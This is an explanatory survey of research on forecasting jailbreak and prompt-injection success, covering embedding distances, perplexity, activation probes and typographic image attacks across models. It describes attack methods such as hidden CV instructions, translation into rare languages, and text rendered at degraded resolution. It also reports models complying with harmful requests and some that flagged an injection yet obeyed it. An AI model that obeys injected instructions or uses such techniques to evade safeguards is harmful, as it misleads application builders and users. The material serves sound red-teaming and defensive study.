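# Predicting whether an attack on an AI model will succeed from embeddings, perplexity and internal activations

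## What is being predicted, and from what information

A large language model responds to text by generating more text, one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and companies that build products on them add standing instructions about what the product may do. An attack is an input written to get around the refusals or the instructions. Some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never, and an attack that works on one model may fail on another. Someone can test an attack by running it on the model in question, called the target model, and checking the reply. Researchers who study attack prediction look for a way to forecast the result that takes less effort. They use a score, called a predictor or proxy, that can be computed from the text of the attack or from numbers inside a model.

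Red teams, testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, use predictors to choose which attacks to try. Defenders use them to choose which incoming prompts to examine more closely.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "jailbreak" only for an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output, most often its refusals. A prompt injection overrides the instructions of whoever built the application. The user can type the overriding instruction (direct injection), or an attacker, who doesn't need access to the system, can plant it in a document or web page that the model will read later (indirect injection). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling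 a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it. An injection that reaches the model as text inside an image is called a typographic injection.

The CV trick can work because a language model has no separate channel for commands. A database can keep a command apart from the data it operates on, but a language model, as David C explains, receives both as text and predicts the next token from it.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap in practice. NIST describes attackers who inject a jailbreak, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The difference matters for prediction because a jailbreak succeeds when the model produces material it should have withheld, while an injection succeeds when the model obeys the wrong party. The injected instruction may look harmless, such as a line in a CV telling the model to approve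 the job application. A score that detects dangerous subject matter might therefore sort jailbreaks well but miss the instruction in the CV.

### The cost of running the attack

A single attempt is easy to run but reveals little. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests, two Anthropic models (Fable 5 and Opus 4.8) and four attack families (groups of attacks that share a method, such as role-play). That took hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the testers then judged every apparent success a second time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 plain harmful requests, with no attack applied, to four small open models under 20 sampling settings, which produced 70,080 responses to label.

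The results also become outdated. When Anthropic documented Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it tested the new model's resistance to attacks again. On coding and computer-use tests, the model's resistance fell between that of two predecessors. One might have guessed this result, but confirming it required testing the new model.

Each response also has to be labeled by a judge, which is a rule, a model or a person that decides whether the response counts as a success. If a model opens its reply with an apology and a refusal but then helps anyway, a rule that searches for refusal phrases records a failed attack, while a person who reads to the end records a successful one.

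### Four questions behind the word "success"

Studies use "attack success" to mean four different things: whether an input is an attack, whether it gets past a filter, whether the model understands it, and whether the model complies. A predictor that works well for one of these may be useless for the others.

Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, wrote 250 injection prompts in ten categories and reported a success rate for each category. The study counts a prompt as successful when the defence lets it through, so every category scores 1.00 when there is no defence. Against the strictest of three filters, prompts that disguise their text with encodings or altered characters scored 0.76, and prompts that assign the model a new persona scored 0.12. The victim was a rule-based simulation, so the 0.76 measures only how often disguised prompts get past the filter, and the study doesn't show whether a real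 model could decode the text and would then do what it asks. Wang also reports 97.6% for disguise combined with emotional pleading, but this figure was calculated rather than measured. The formula combines the two separate rates as if they were independent, then adds a bonus for methods that complement each other.

Whether the model understands the input is a separate question among the four because some attacks rely on inputs that the model can read but does not refuse. NIST describes these inputs as outside the material of the model's safety training but within the range of its general abilities. A disguised request fails if the disguise is so light that the model recognises the request and refuses, or so heavy that the model cannot read it. A score that measures only how odd the input looks would keep rising past the point where the attack stops working.

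A model can also fail before the question of compliance arises. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injections that people had planted and sampled 100 distinct ones. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats, and inspected all 5,200 outputs by hand.

| Page format | Model followed the injection | Run ended in an error |
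|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models complied least often when given raw server responses, in 0.2% of runs. But a quarter of those runs failed because the page was too long for the model, and failing to produce usable output is not evidence of resistance. Excluding the failed runs raises the compliance rate only to about 0.3%, still far below the rate for plain text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to markup, which shows the model that the instruction is in a hidden part of the page. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because small models failed most often on long pages and were also the most likely to obey.

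In six runs the model pointed out the injection but still followed it in the same response, so recognising an attack and declining to comply are separate events.

### Success as a probability

Most applications let a model choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. Larsen sorted responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and found that 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, changed category at least once in 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the label from many runs 92.5% of the time. A single run is good enough for a rough survey but poor for studying borderline requests, where the changes are concentrated.

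So the thing to predict is a probability. Write *p* for the chance that one response to a given prompt, from a given model at given settings, counts as a success. If someone tries *K* times and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single try succeeds 1% of the time (*p* = 0.01). With 90 tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%, even though the attack has not improved.

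The attack success rate is, loosely, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates two versions of it. One averages over all attempts, and the other counts a harmful request as broken if any of its *N* attempts succeeds. The two can differ widely. For example, suppose the same ten requests are tried on two models. On model A, every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. On model B, one request always succeeds and the other nine never do. Both models have an average rate of 10%, but after 20 attempts per request, the any-success rate is about 88% for A and still 10% for B.

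Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect in published comparisons. The usual success rate counts goals, meaning harmful requests, rather than attacks, so a researcher can raise it by allowing more tries per goal. They sent 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B, one of the models in that comparison. The earlier study had reported success on 31% of the requests with one response each. With 50 responses each at a high temperature, the share rose to 83%. The best jailbreak in the comparison had scored 88%, with about as many tries and a slightly different judge. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, which inflates all of these rates, but the rates can still be compared with each other, and they suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from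 the number of tries.

In real attacks, too, *p* varies widely between cases. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, without safeguards, an injection attack on a system that operates a graphical interface succeeds 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would be enough to reach 78.6%, and success within 200 would be practically certain. Evidently, attacks succeed almost immediately in some cases and hardly ever in others. The same documentation reports no success in 200 attempts in a coding environment.

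This unevenness makes prediction possible, because no score could rank attempts that all had the same chance of success. It also means that researchers have to specify what their predictor forecasts, since the average of ten samples and the worst of ten are different targets.

### How far the judge changes the label

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests throughout. They scored the results in three ways: with a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a Qwen3 language model that followed a written scoring guide. One attack translates the request into a language that is scarce in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back.

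| Judge | Success rate of the translation attack | Success rate of plain requests to Llama 2, best of 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 96.0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 62.7% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with scoring guide | 2.7% | 50% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight under two of these judges and last under the third. Most of its 96.0% seems to be an error of the phrase search. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help. For the plain requests, one of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the true figure at roughly 42%, close to the Qwen3 judge's figure.

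Which judge is stricter depends on the attack, though. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the Qwen3 judge. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels in this setting, and the study covered only 50 requests to three small models. It shows that the labels disagree but provides weaker evidence about which are correct.

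*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested automated judges on 596 responses that three people had each rated. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models used as judges wrongly flagged fewer responses but missed far more harmful ones. The best caught 65% of the harmful responses and the worst 6%. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful responses reversed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts on them. These models were small and used an untuned prompt, so a stronger judge may well do better. Still, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* finds that no judging method, including majority votes among several judges, clearly matches human judgement best.

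Chouldechova and colleagues write down how such errors enter the reported rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The reported attack success rate is 60% on the first model, where the judge errs mainly by counting failed attacks as successes, and 46% on the second, where it errs mainly by missing successes. A reader would conclude that the second model is safer.

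A predictor trained on these labels also learns their errors. For the translation attack, a predictor trained on the phrase-search labels would learn to associate Zulu with success, while one trained on the Qwen3 labels would learn to associate it with failure. Gao proposes multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. This corrects the average when a judge flags too much, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and a predictor for single prompts learns from individual labels.

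### Units of prediction

Saying that a predictor works can mean at least five things, depending on what it predicts. It may predict whether a single prompt will succeed against a given model. It may predict the success rate over many runs in one test condition, which is a fixed combination of circumstances, such as plain-text web pages given to small models. It may also predict how well a particular attack does across many prompts, whether an attack that beats one model will beat another, or how vulnerable a model is overall.

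Evidence at one level does not carry over to another. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, compliance differed clearly by page format, at 3.9% against 0.2%, but the best guess for any single plain-text page is still that the injection will fail. A relation can even reverse between levels. Within each of Larsen's four models, requests that got more full answers also got less consistent ones. Across the models, however, the most consistent, Gemma 3 12B, refused least often. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to show that a correlation across models cannot be used to predict results for single prompts.

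For single prompts, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful prompt above a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't measure how many of the top-ranked prompts would succeed, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all attempts that succeed.

### What a predictor can read

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and similar items have embeddings that are close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose an encoder, the model that computes embeddings, turns "I forgot my password" into (0.9, 0.1), "I can't log in" into (0.8, 0.3) and "add salt to the soup" into (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and equals 1 when the directions are the same. It is 0.97 for the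 two login sentences and 0.22 for the password and soup sentences. A predictor might use cosine similarity to measure how close a prompt is to known attacks.

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a text are, on average, according to a language model. A model that gives every next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, and lower probabilities give a higher perplexity.

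Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it reads an input. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) took the list of activations for the prompt's last token from layer 30 of the 36 layers in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. That list reflects everything the model has read so far. Researchers subtract the average list for harmless prompts from the average list for harmful ones and call the result the refusal direction.

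A probe is a small classifier, or a similarly simple formula, trained on activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and returns a score. Biroli sent models many randomly perturbed versions of each harmful prompt and measured how often each version succeeded. He then trained a probe to predict, before the model wrote anything, how success rates differed between versions of the same prompt. On held-out data, the probe accounted for 69% of the variance. The labels came from automated judges, which disagreed widely. On the same responses, one judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. A human audit upheld 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

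These scores demand very different degrees of access to the target model, and they cost very different amounts.

| Access | What has to run | What the score can use | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder only | One small encoder | Distance to known attacks or to the plain request | Anything about the target |
| Small language model | One reading of the prompt | Perplexity | Anything about the target |
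| Surrogate model | An open model in place of the target | Activations, refusals, success on the surrogate | Where surrogate and target differ |
| Part of a forward pass on the target | The target's layers up to the chosen one | Probe scores, refusal direction | Later layers and the answer |
| Full prompt pass, no generation | All of the target's layers, once | Late-layer probes, odds of the first token of the answer | How the answer goes on |
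| A few target responses | The target, several times, plus a judge | A direct estimate of *p* | Rare successes |

Even perplexity, which takes relatively little compute, can be impractical at scale. Khodayari and colleagues considered using it to find injections but decided it would take too much compute for more than a billion pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases instead, checked the 31,206 matches largely by hand, and kept about half. Larsen used features that require no model, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms. These predicted which requests would get inconsistent answers, rather than which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.73.

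People who can reach the target only through a paid interface usually use a surrogate model. A closed service may return the probabilities of its output tokens, but a user with only query access cannot read its activations. NIST reports that certain attacks that researchers optimised on open models also work on closed ones, which is the reason to expect a surrogate to provide any information about the target.

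A probe on the target model doesn't need the target to generate an answer, but the target must still process the prompt up to the layer the probe reads. In all five models that Biroli tested, the probe had no predictive power at the input to the network and did best 80% to 95% of the way through, so stopping at the best layer skips few layers. Most of the saving comes from not generating an answer, because a model reads a whole prompt in one pass but needs a further pass for every token it writes. Without an answer, there is also no need to run a judge.

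Sampling a few responses from the target measures the attack's success probability *p* directly, though on a small scale and with the judge's errors included. This works well when *p* is large, but when *p* is 0.01, ten responses will contain no success about nine times out of ten.

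## Comparing an image of text with the text itself

When someone hides an instruction in a picture, the size, sharpness and tilt of the letters affect whether a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) acts on it. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested a way to compare these options without running the target model. They computed one embedding from the text of a prompt and another from a picture of that text, then measured the distance between the two. They expected a picture to work better as an attack the closer its embedding was to the text's.

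The method needs an encoder that places texts and images in one shared space, and the researchers used two. Jina AI's *Jina CLIP v2* (2024) introduces the first, usually called JinaCLIP. JinaCLIP has a text network and an image network, each of which outputs 1,024 numbers. Its developers trained the two together by contrastive learning, in which the networks receive a batch of images and captions and have to match each image with its own caption by cosine similarity. *jina-clip-v2* (Koukounas, Mastrapas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model handles complex visual documents better than its predecessor. This is relevant because a picture of a prompt looks more like a scanned page than like a photograph.

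The second encoder is Qwen3-VL-Embedding. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the vision-language model Qwen3-VL so that one network processes both texts and images. The smaller version, used here, outputs 2,048 numbers.

Text-image similarity had already predicted attack success in a simpler setting. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, pasted single words onto photographs to make an image classifier mislabel them. Across 579 words and 30,940 photographs, the attack worked more often when the word's embedding was already close to the photograph's. But the classifier was a CLIP model, which picks the label whose embedding is nearest to the image's, so similarity was part of how it chose a label. When the target is a chat model, the encoder used to measure similarity is a separate system, and the target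 may read the words correctly and still refuse, which a classifier cannot do.

### The distance formula

Let **u** be the embedding of the picture and **v** the embedding of the text. The first step divides each list by its own length, so that both have length 1 and only their directions matter. The second takes the ordinary straight-line distance between them, the L2 distance:

*d* = ‖ **u**/‖**u**‖ − **v**/‖**v**‖ ‖

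This is cosine similarity in another form. The squared length of a difference equals the two squared lengths added together, minus twice the dot product. Here both lengths are 1, and the dot product of two lists of length 1 is their cosine, so

*d*² = 1 + 1 − 2 cos = 2 − 2 cos, and therefore cos = 1 − *d*²/2.

The distance is 0 for identical directions, √2 (about 1.41) for perpendicular ones, and 2 for opposite ones. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the login sentences (cosine 0.97) are about 0.25 apart, and the password and soup sentences (cosine 0.22) are 1.25 apart.

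The conversion makes the published distances easier to interpret. Each encoder's average distance was largest and smallest at the font sizes below.

| Encoder | Font size | Mean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| JinaCLIP | 6px | 1.265 | 0.20 |
| JinaCLIP | 28px | 1.090 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 6px | 0.976 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 26px | 0.739 | 0.73 |

Converting the average distance to a cosine only approximates the average cosine, but the distances vary so little between prompts that the error doesn't reach the second decimal place.

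The cosine is only 0.41 even for a large, clear picture of exactly the same words because images and texts tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes this separation for CLIP-type encoders. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named it the modality gap and traced it to two causes. An untrained network confines its outputs to a narrow cone, so two networks start with cones in different places, and contrastive training then keeps the cones some distance apart. A distance is therefore informative only when compared with others from the same encoder, so it is not evidence about the pictures that Qwen3-VL-Embedding's worst average distance is smaller than JinaCLIP's best.

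### Font sizes and distortions

Balakrishnan and colleagues took 1,000 attack prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, choosing ones short enough to fit in 28-pixel type on a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image. They drew each prompt in black on white at twelve font sizes, then sent each image to the four target models with a neutral request to follow the instructions in it. They reached three of the models through a cloud service with its extra filters turned off and ran the fourth, Qwen3-VL-4B, themselves.

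These harmful requests come from the user, so the experiment measures jailbreaks delivered through typographic injection. It doesn't test whether a model obeys a harmless-looking command that a third party put in a document.

GPT-4o judged the responses using a lenient rule that counted an attack as successful if the response contained anything that could help someone with harmful intent, even among warnings. GPT-4o was also one of the four targets, so it judged its own answers too.

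| Font size | JinaCLIP distance | Qwen3-VL-Embedding distance | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6px | 1.265 | 0.976 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8px | 1.242 | 0.839 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10px | 1.192 | 0.829 | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12px | 1.155 | 0.813 | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 14px | 1.126 | 0.813 | 6.1% | 18.6% | 72.6% | 41.4% |
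| 16px | 1.113 | 0.814 | 6.0% | 17.4% | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| 18px | 1.118 | 0.799 | 6.6% | 17.8% | 74.5% | 44.1% |
| 20px | 1.115 | 0.795 | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 22px | 1.111 | 0.782 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 46.6% |
| 24px | 1.099 | 0.755 | 6.2% | 16.7% | 74.8% | 46.4% |
| 26px | 1.098 | 0.739 | 6.6% | 18.3% | 74.6% | 45.3% |
| 28px | 1.090 | 0.773 | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Plain text | – | – | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

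Success rises steeply up to about 10px and then levels off. The plain-text row shows that drawing the prompt as an image protected GPT-4o and Claude considerably but made almost no difference to Qwen3-VL. Success rates also differ widely between models. At 20px, the average JinaCLIP distance is 1.115 for every model, but the attack succeeds 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 73.8% of the time on Mistral. The distance contains no information about the target model, so it cannot be used to rank models by vulnerability.

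In a second experiment, the researchers kept the type at 20px and distorted the images by tilting them 30 or 90 degrees, blurring them, adding noise, changing the colours or contrast, or combining blur, noise and low contrast. The paper describes ten transformations, but its results cover nine distortions and the undistorted image. Heavy blur had the strongest effect on three of the four models. It raised the JinaCLIP distance from 1.110 to 1.244 and cut the attack success rate on Claude from 18.0% to 0.7%.

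Balakrishnan and colleagues then computed Pearson's *r* for each combination of encoder and target. An *r* of −1 means that success falls in a perfectly straight line as distance grows, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

| Target model | JinaCLIP, sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, sizes | JinaCLIP, distortions | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.795 | −0.843 | −0.829 | −0.628 |
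| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.725 | −0.812 | −0.893 | −0.880 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.714 | −0.899 | −0.805 | −0.987 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.799 | −0.934 | −0.717 | −0.965 |

All eight correlations across font sizes, from −0.71 to −0.93, are significant at the 1% level. The paper concludes that the same is true for the distortions, but its table contradicts this. The correlation of −0.628 for GPT-4o has a p-value of 0.052, so it is not significant even at the 5% level. The correlation of −0.717 for Qwen3-VL has a p-value of 0.020, so it is significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level.

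Qwen3-VL-Embedding does better than JinaCLIP across font sizes, possibly in part because it takes images at higher resolution. Jina AI lists JinaCLIP's image input size as 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height of the pictures in the experiment. If the software shrank each picture to fit, 12px type reached the encoder at about 6px. Li and colleagues allowed images of up to about 1.3 million pixels when training Qwen3-VL-Embedding, enough for these pictures at full size. The distances fit this explanation. Qwen3-VL-Embedding's largest drop comes between 6px and 8px, where attack success on Mistral jumps from 15.0% to 67.9%. JinaCLIP's distance hardly changes there and keeps falling until about 16px, well after success has levelled off. If an encoder needs larger letters than the target model does, its distance will be a poor guide to the font size at which attacks start to work.

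### What the correlations are made of

Each of these correlations is calculated from twelve points, or ten for the distortions. Each point pairs the mean distance of up to 1,000 pictures drawn in one way with the share of them that succeeded. A value of −0.93 therefore means that if the whole set of prompts lies closer to its text in one style than in another, the set will probably succeed more often in that style. It doesn't show which of two prompts in the same style is more likely to work, and the paper reports no correlation for individual prompts.

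Even when comparing conditions, much of the result comes from the smallest font sizes. The figures below were recalculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper. With all twelve sizes, the calculation reproduces the published −0.795 for JinaCLIP and GPT-4o. The last two columns leave out 6px and 8px, where the text is barely legible.

| Target model | JinaCLIP, all twelve sizes | JinaCLIP, 10px to 28px | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 10px to 28px |
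|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.795 | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.725 | +0.80 | +0.46 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.714 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.799 | −0.57 | −0.59 |

For GPT-4o the relation disappears, and for Claude it reverses: pictures further from their text succeed slightly more often. With ten points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and only Claude's +0.80 does. That value depends heavily on the result at 10px, where Claude complied 21.6% of the time. Without it, the correlation over the other nine sizes is +0.40.

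Cutting off the ends of a range weakens almost any correlation, but the distance still varies a good deal among the legible sizes. JinaCLIP's average distance falls from 1.192 to 1.090 between 10px and 28px, more than half of its total fall, while success on GPT-4o goes from 6.4% to 5.7%. A better defence of the predictor is that there was little variation in success to predict. Balakrishnan and colleagues report results for undistorted 20px pictures in both experiments, and GPT-4o complied with 7.7% of them in one and 6.0% in the other. That difference is nearly as large as the whole spread across the ten legible sizes, so most of the variation among those sizes is probably noise, which no predictor could forecast.

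The correlations for the distortions hold up somewhat better under the same test. Without the two most severe distortions, heavy blur and the triple combination, the recalculated JinaCLIP correlations are between −0.51 and −0.70. They are weaker and, with eight points, no longer significant, but they are still negative. They come mostly from the tilted pictures, which also show that distance alone doesn't determine compliance. A moderate blur and a 30-degree tilt put the pictures at nearly the same distance from their text, 1.162 and 1.150, but Mistral complied with 73.5% of the blurred pictures and only 37.7% of the tilted ones. The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude as relatively unaffected by tilting, which is right for GPT-4o, but Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3%.

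### Failure across attack families

The prompts in the experiment came from four attack families, so it is also possible to compare different kinds of text at the same 20px type size. GCG attacks add an optimised string of characters to a request. TAP uses a second language model to write and refine prompts, and GPTFuzz produces variations on existing jailbreaks. The largest group is other jailbreak prompts.

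| Attack family | Prompts | JinaCLIP distance | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, image | Claude, image | Mistral, image | Qwen3-VL, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 62 | 1.07 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 58.1% | 38.7% |
| GCG | 229 | 1.09 | 76.4% | 4.9% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% |
| TAP | 125 | 1.12 | 71.2% | 38.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Other jailbreaks | 582 | 1.13 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 21.0% | 73.7% | 37.5% |

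A smaller distance between an image and its text does not mean a better attack. GPTFuzz images are the closest to their text, but none of the 62 succeeded on GPT-4o, while TAP images are further away and succeeded 38.4% of the time. On Claude, the two closest families did worse than the two most distant. A red team that used the distance to choose between families would have started with the wrong one for both GPT-4o and Mistral.

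Balakrishnan and colleagues think the GPTFuzz and GCG images lie closer because those prompts are shorter and more structured. If so, the distance between families reflects the form of the text and has little to do with how legible or persuasive it is. They also suggest that GPT-4o may specifically filter GPTFuzz attacks that arrive as images, since 31 of the 62 prompts worked as text but none worked as images. Nobody has tested this explanation. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

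### Reading the text and complying with it

Both results make sense if success has two parts. The target has to read the words, and having read them it has to comply:

P(success) = P(reads the text) × P(complies, given that it has read it)

This assumes that a model never complies with a request it hasn't read. Changing the font size mainly changes the first factor. Below 10px, the models and the encoders often cannot read the text, and the distance and the success rate change together. From 10px upwards, the first factor is near its maximum, so success depends almost entirely on the second. Changing the attack family at a fixed, legible size mainly changes the second factor, and the distance contains little information about it.

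We can roughly estimate the first factor from the published rates if we assume that models can read everything from 10px upwards and comply with legible text equally often at every size. The share of 6px prompts each model read is then its success rate at 6px divided by its average over the ten larger sizes. This is about 5% for GPT-4o, 7% for Claude, 20% for Mistral and 53% for Qwen3-VL. So a single distance cannot suit every target, even as a test of legibility.

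*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), a follow-up, deliberately reduces the distance between the image and the text. It reports that whether a smaller distance leads to a successful attack depends on two factors, readability and refusal. Before altering any images to reduce the distance, Balakrishnan and Mendapara sorted failures by cause, using 50 prompts that worked on GPT-4o as text but failed as degraded images. All 50 failed at 6px, 35 because the text was unreadable and 10 because the model refused. All 50 also failed in 20px type rotated by 90 degrees, 12 because the text was unreadable and 28 because the model refused.

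In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated reading from complying more directly, using injections rather than harmful requests. They inserted commands into documents, converted the documents to page images, and gave the same pages to a model for different tasks. In one, the model had to transcribe the inserted command. In another, it answered an ordinary question about the document, and the researchers checked whether it also carried out the command.

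| Model | Inserted command | Transcribed it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Add a marker to the answer | 91% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano | Add a marker to the answer | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Add a marker to the answer | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Replace the answer with a set phrase | 76% | 77% |

Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed both kinds of command at similar rates, but carried out one in most cases and never carried out the other. Transcription is an imperfect test of reading, because the request to transcribe is itself an instruction that the model may not follow. When Qwen received the documents as plain text, it obeyed the command to replace the answer in 89 of 90 cases instead of copying it out. A model with a low transcription rate may therefore still have read the command, but a high rate combined with no compliance is hard to explain as a failure to read it.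 In another test, the user gave permission to follow the document's commands, and Gemini then added a marker or reformatted the answer every time it was commanded to. The pages were unchanged, so the embedding distance would have been the same with and without permission.

Training can also change how readily a model obeys instructions in images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) propose drawing all untrusted text as images to defend against injection. In one of their tests, this cut the success rate of standard injections against GPT-5.4 mini from 75% to zero, while the model still correctly answered the comprehension questions about the documents. They suspected that models obey text more readily than images because developers teach them to follow instructions mostly in text. To check, they trained three open models on harmless instructions drawn as images,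 and the success rate of image injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The distances computed with an outside encoder would have been identical before and after this training.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that refusing harmful content and following an instruction are distinct behaviours, and they regard both as weaker for images. Weaker refusal helps a jailbreak, while weaker instruction-following hinders an injection, so turning the same words into an image can move the second factor in the formula in opposite directions for the two kinds of attack.

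### When harder reading raises compliance

In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poor legibility helps an attack, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a separate factor that can only hurt one. They wrapped 770 harmful requests in a role-play scenario and rendered them as images at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch. The attacks failed at the lowest resolutions, where the models could read nothing. They succeeded most often at intermediate resolutions, where the models could still transcribe most of the text, and less often at the highest resolutions, where the models could read it.

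Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of these requests as plain text but with 42.9% of them as images at 60 dots per inch, where it still transcribed 92% of the characters correctly. A large Qwen3-VL model complied with 67.4% at the resolution where it complied most and 35.1% at a high resolution. It still complied with 69.4% when the researchers padded the low-resolution images to the dimensions of the sharp ones, so the images' small size doesn't explain the difference. The researchers propose that deciphering the text interferes with the model's check for harm. Making Qwen3-VL transcribe the text and assess its safety before answering reduced its rate to about 4%, which supports this hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. The peak figures are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of nine resolutions, but the increase is too large and too consistent across ten models to be explained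 by that selection.

Song and colleagues didn't compute embedding distances. If distance grows as pictures get worse, as Balakrishnan and colleagues found, then attacks in this middle range would succeed more often at greater distances, the opposite of the published correlation. The reversed sign for Claude between 10px and 28px may be a slight form of the same effect, but a single high value at 10px is weak evidence.

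The two studies disagree most about blur. Song and colleagues found that blurring raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 8.1% to 64.9%, while in the earlier experiment heavy blur lowered it on all four models. The studies used different prompts and different amounts of blur, and Song and colleagues cropped each picture to the edges of its text instead of leaving the text on a large white square. It is unknown which of these differences matters. The limitations that Balakrishnan and colleagues list include the use of a single dataset, a single rendering style (black text on white) and a small number of models, and the absence of very long prompts.

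Their threshold of about 10px doesn't hold for other layouts either. On Liu and colleagues' document pages, Qwen3-VL-8B's compliance with the command to replace its answer still rose by more than 25 percentage points when the type was enlarged from 20px to 32px.

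## Scoring the attack text by perplexity and similarity

The distance between a picture and its text can be measured only when an attack contains both. Most attacks are plain text, which can be scored by perplexity and similarity instead. Perplexity measures how far the wording departs from ordinary language, and similarity measures how close it is to previously collected attacks. Neither requires the target model, so a prompt's scores are the same whichever model it targets.

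### The perplexity formula

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, perplexity is

PPL(*x*) = exp[ −(1/*n*) × Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens. The negative logarithm of a token's probability, its negative log-likelihood, is 0 for a token that the model was certain of and grows as the token becomes less likely. The formula averages these values and then undoes the logarithm.

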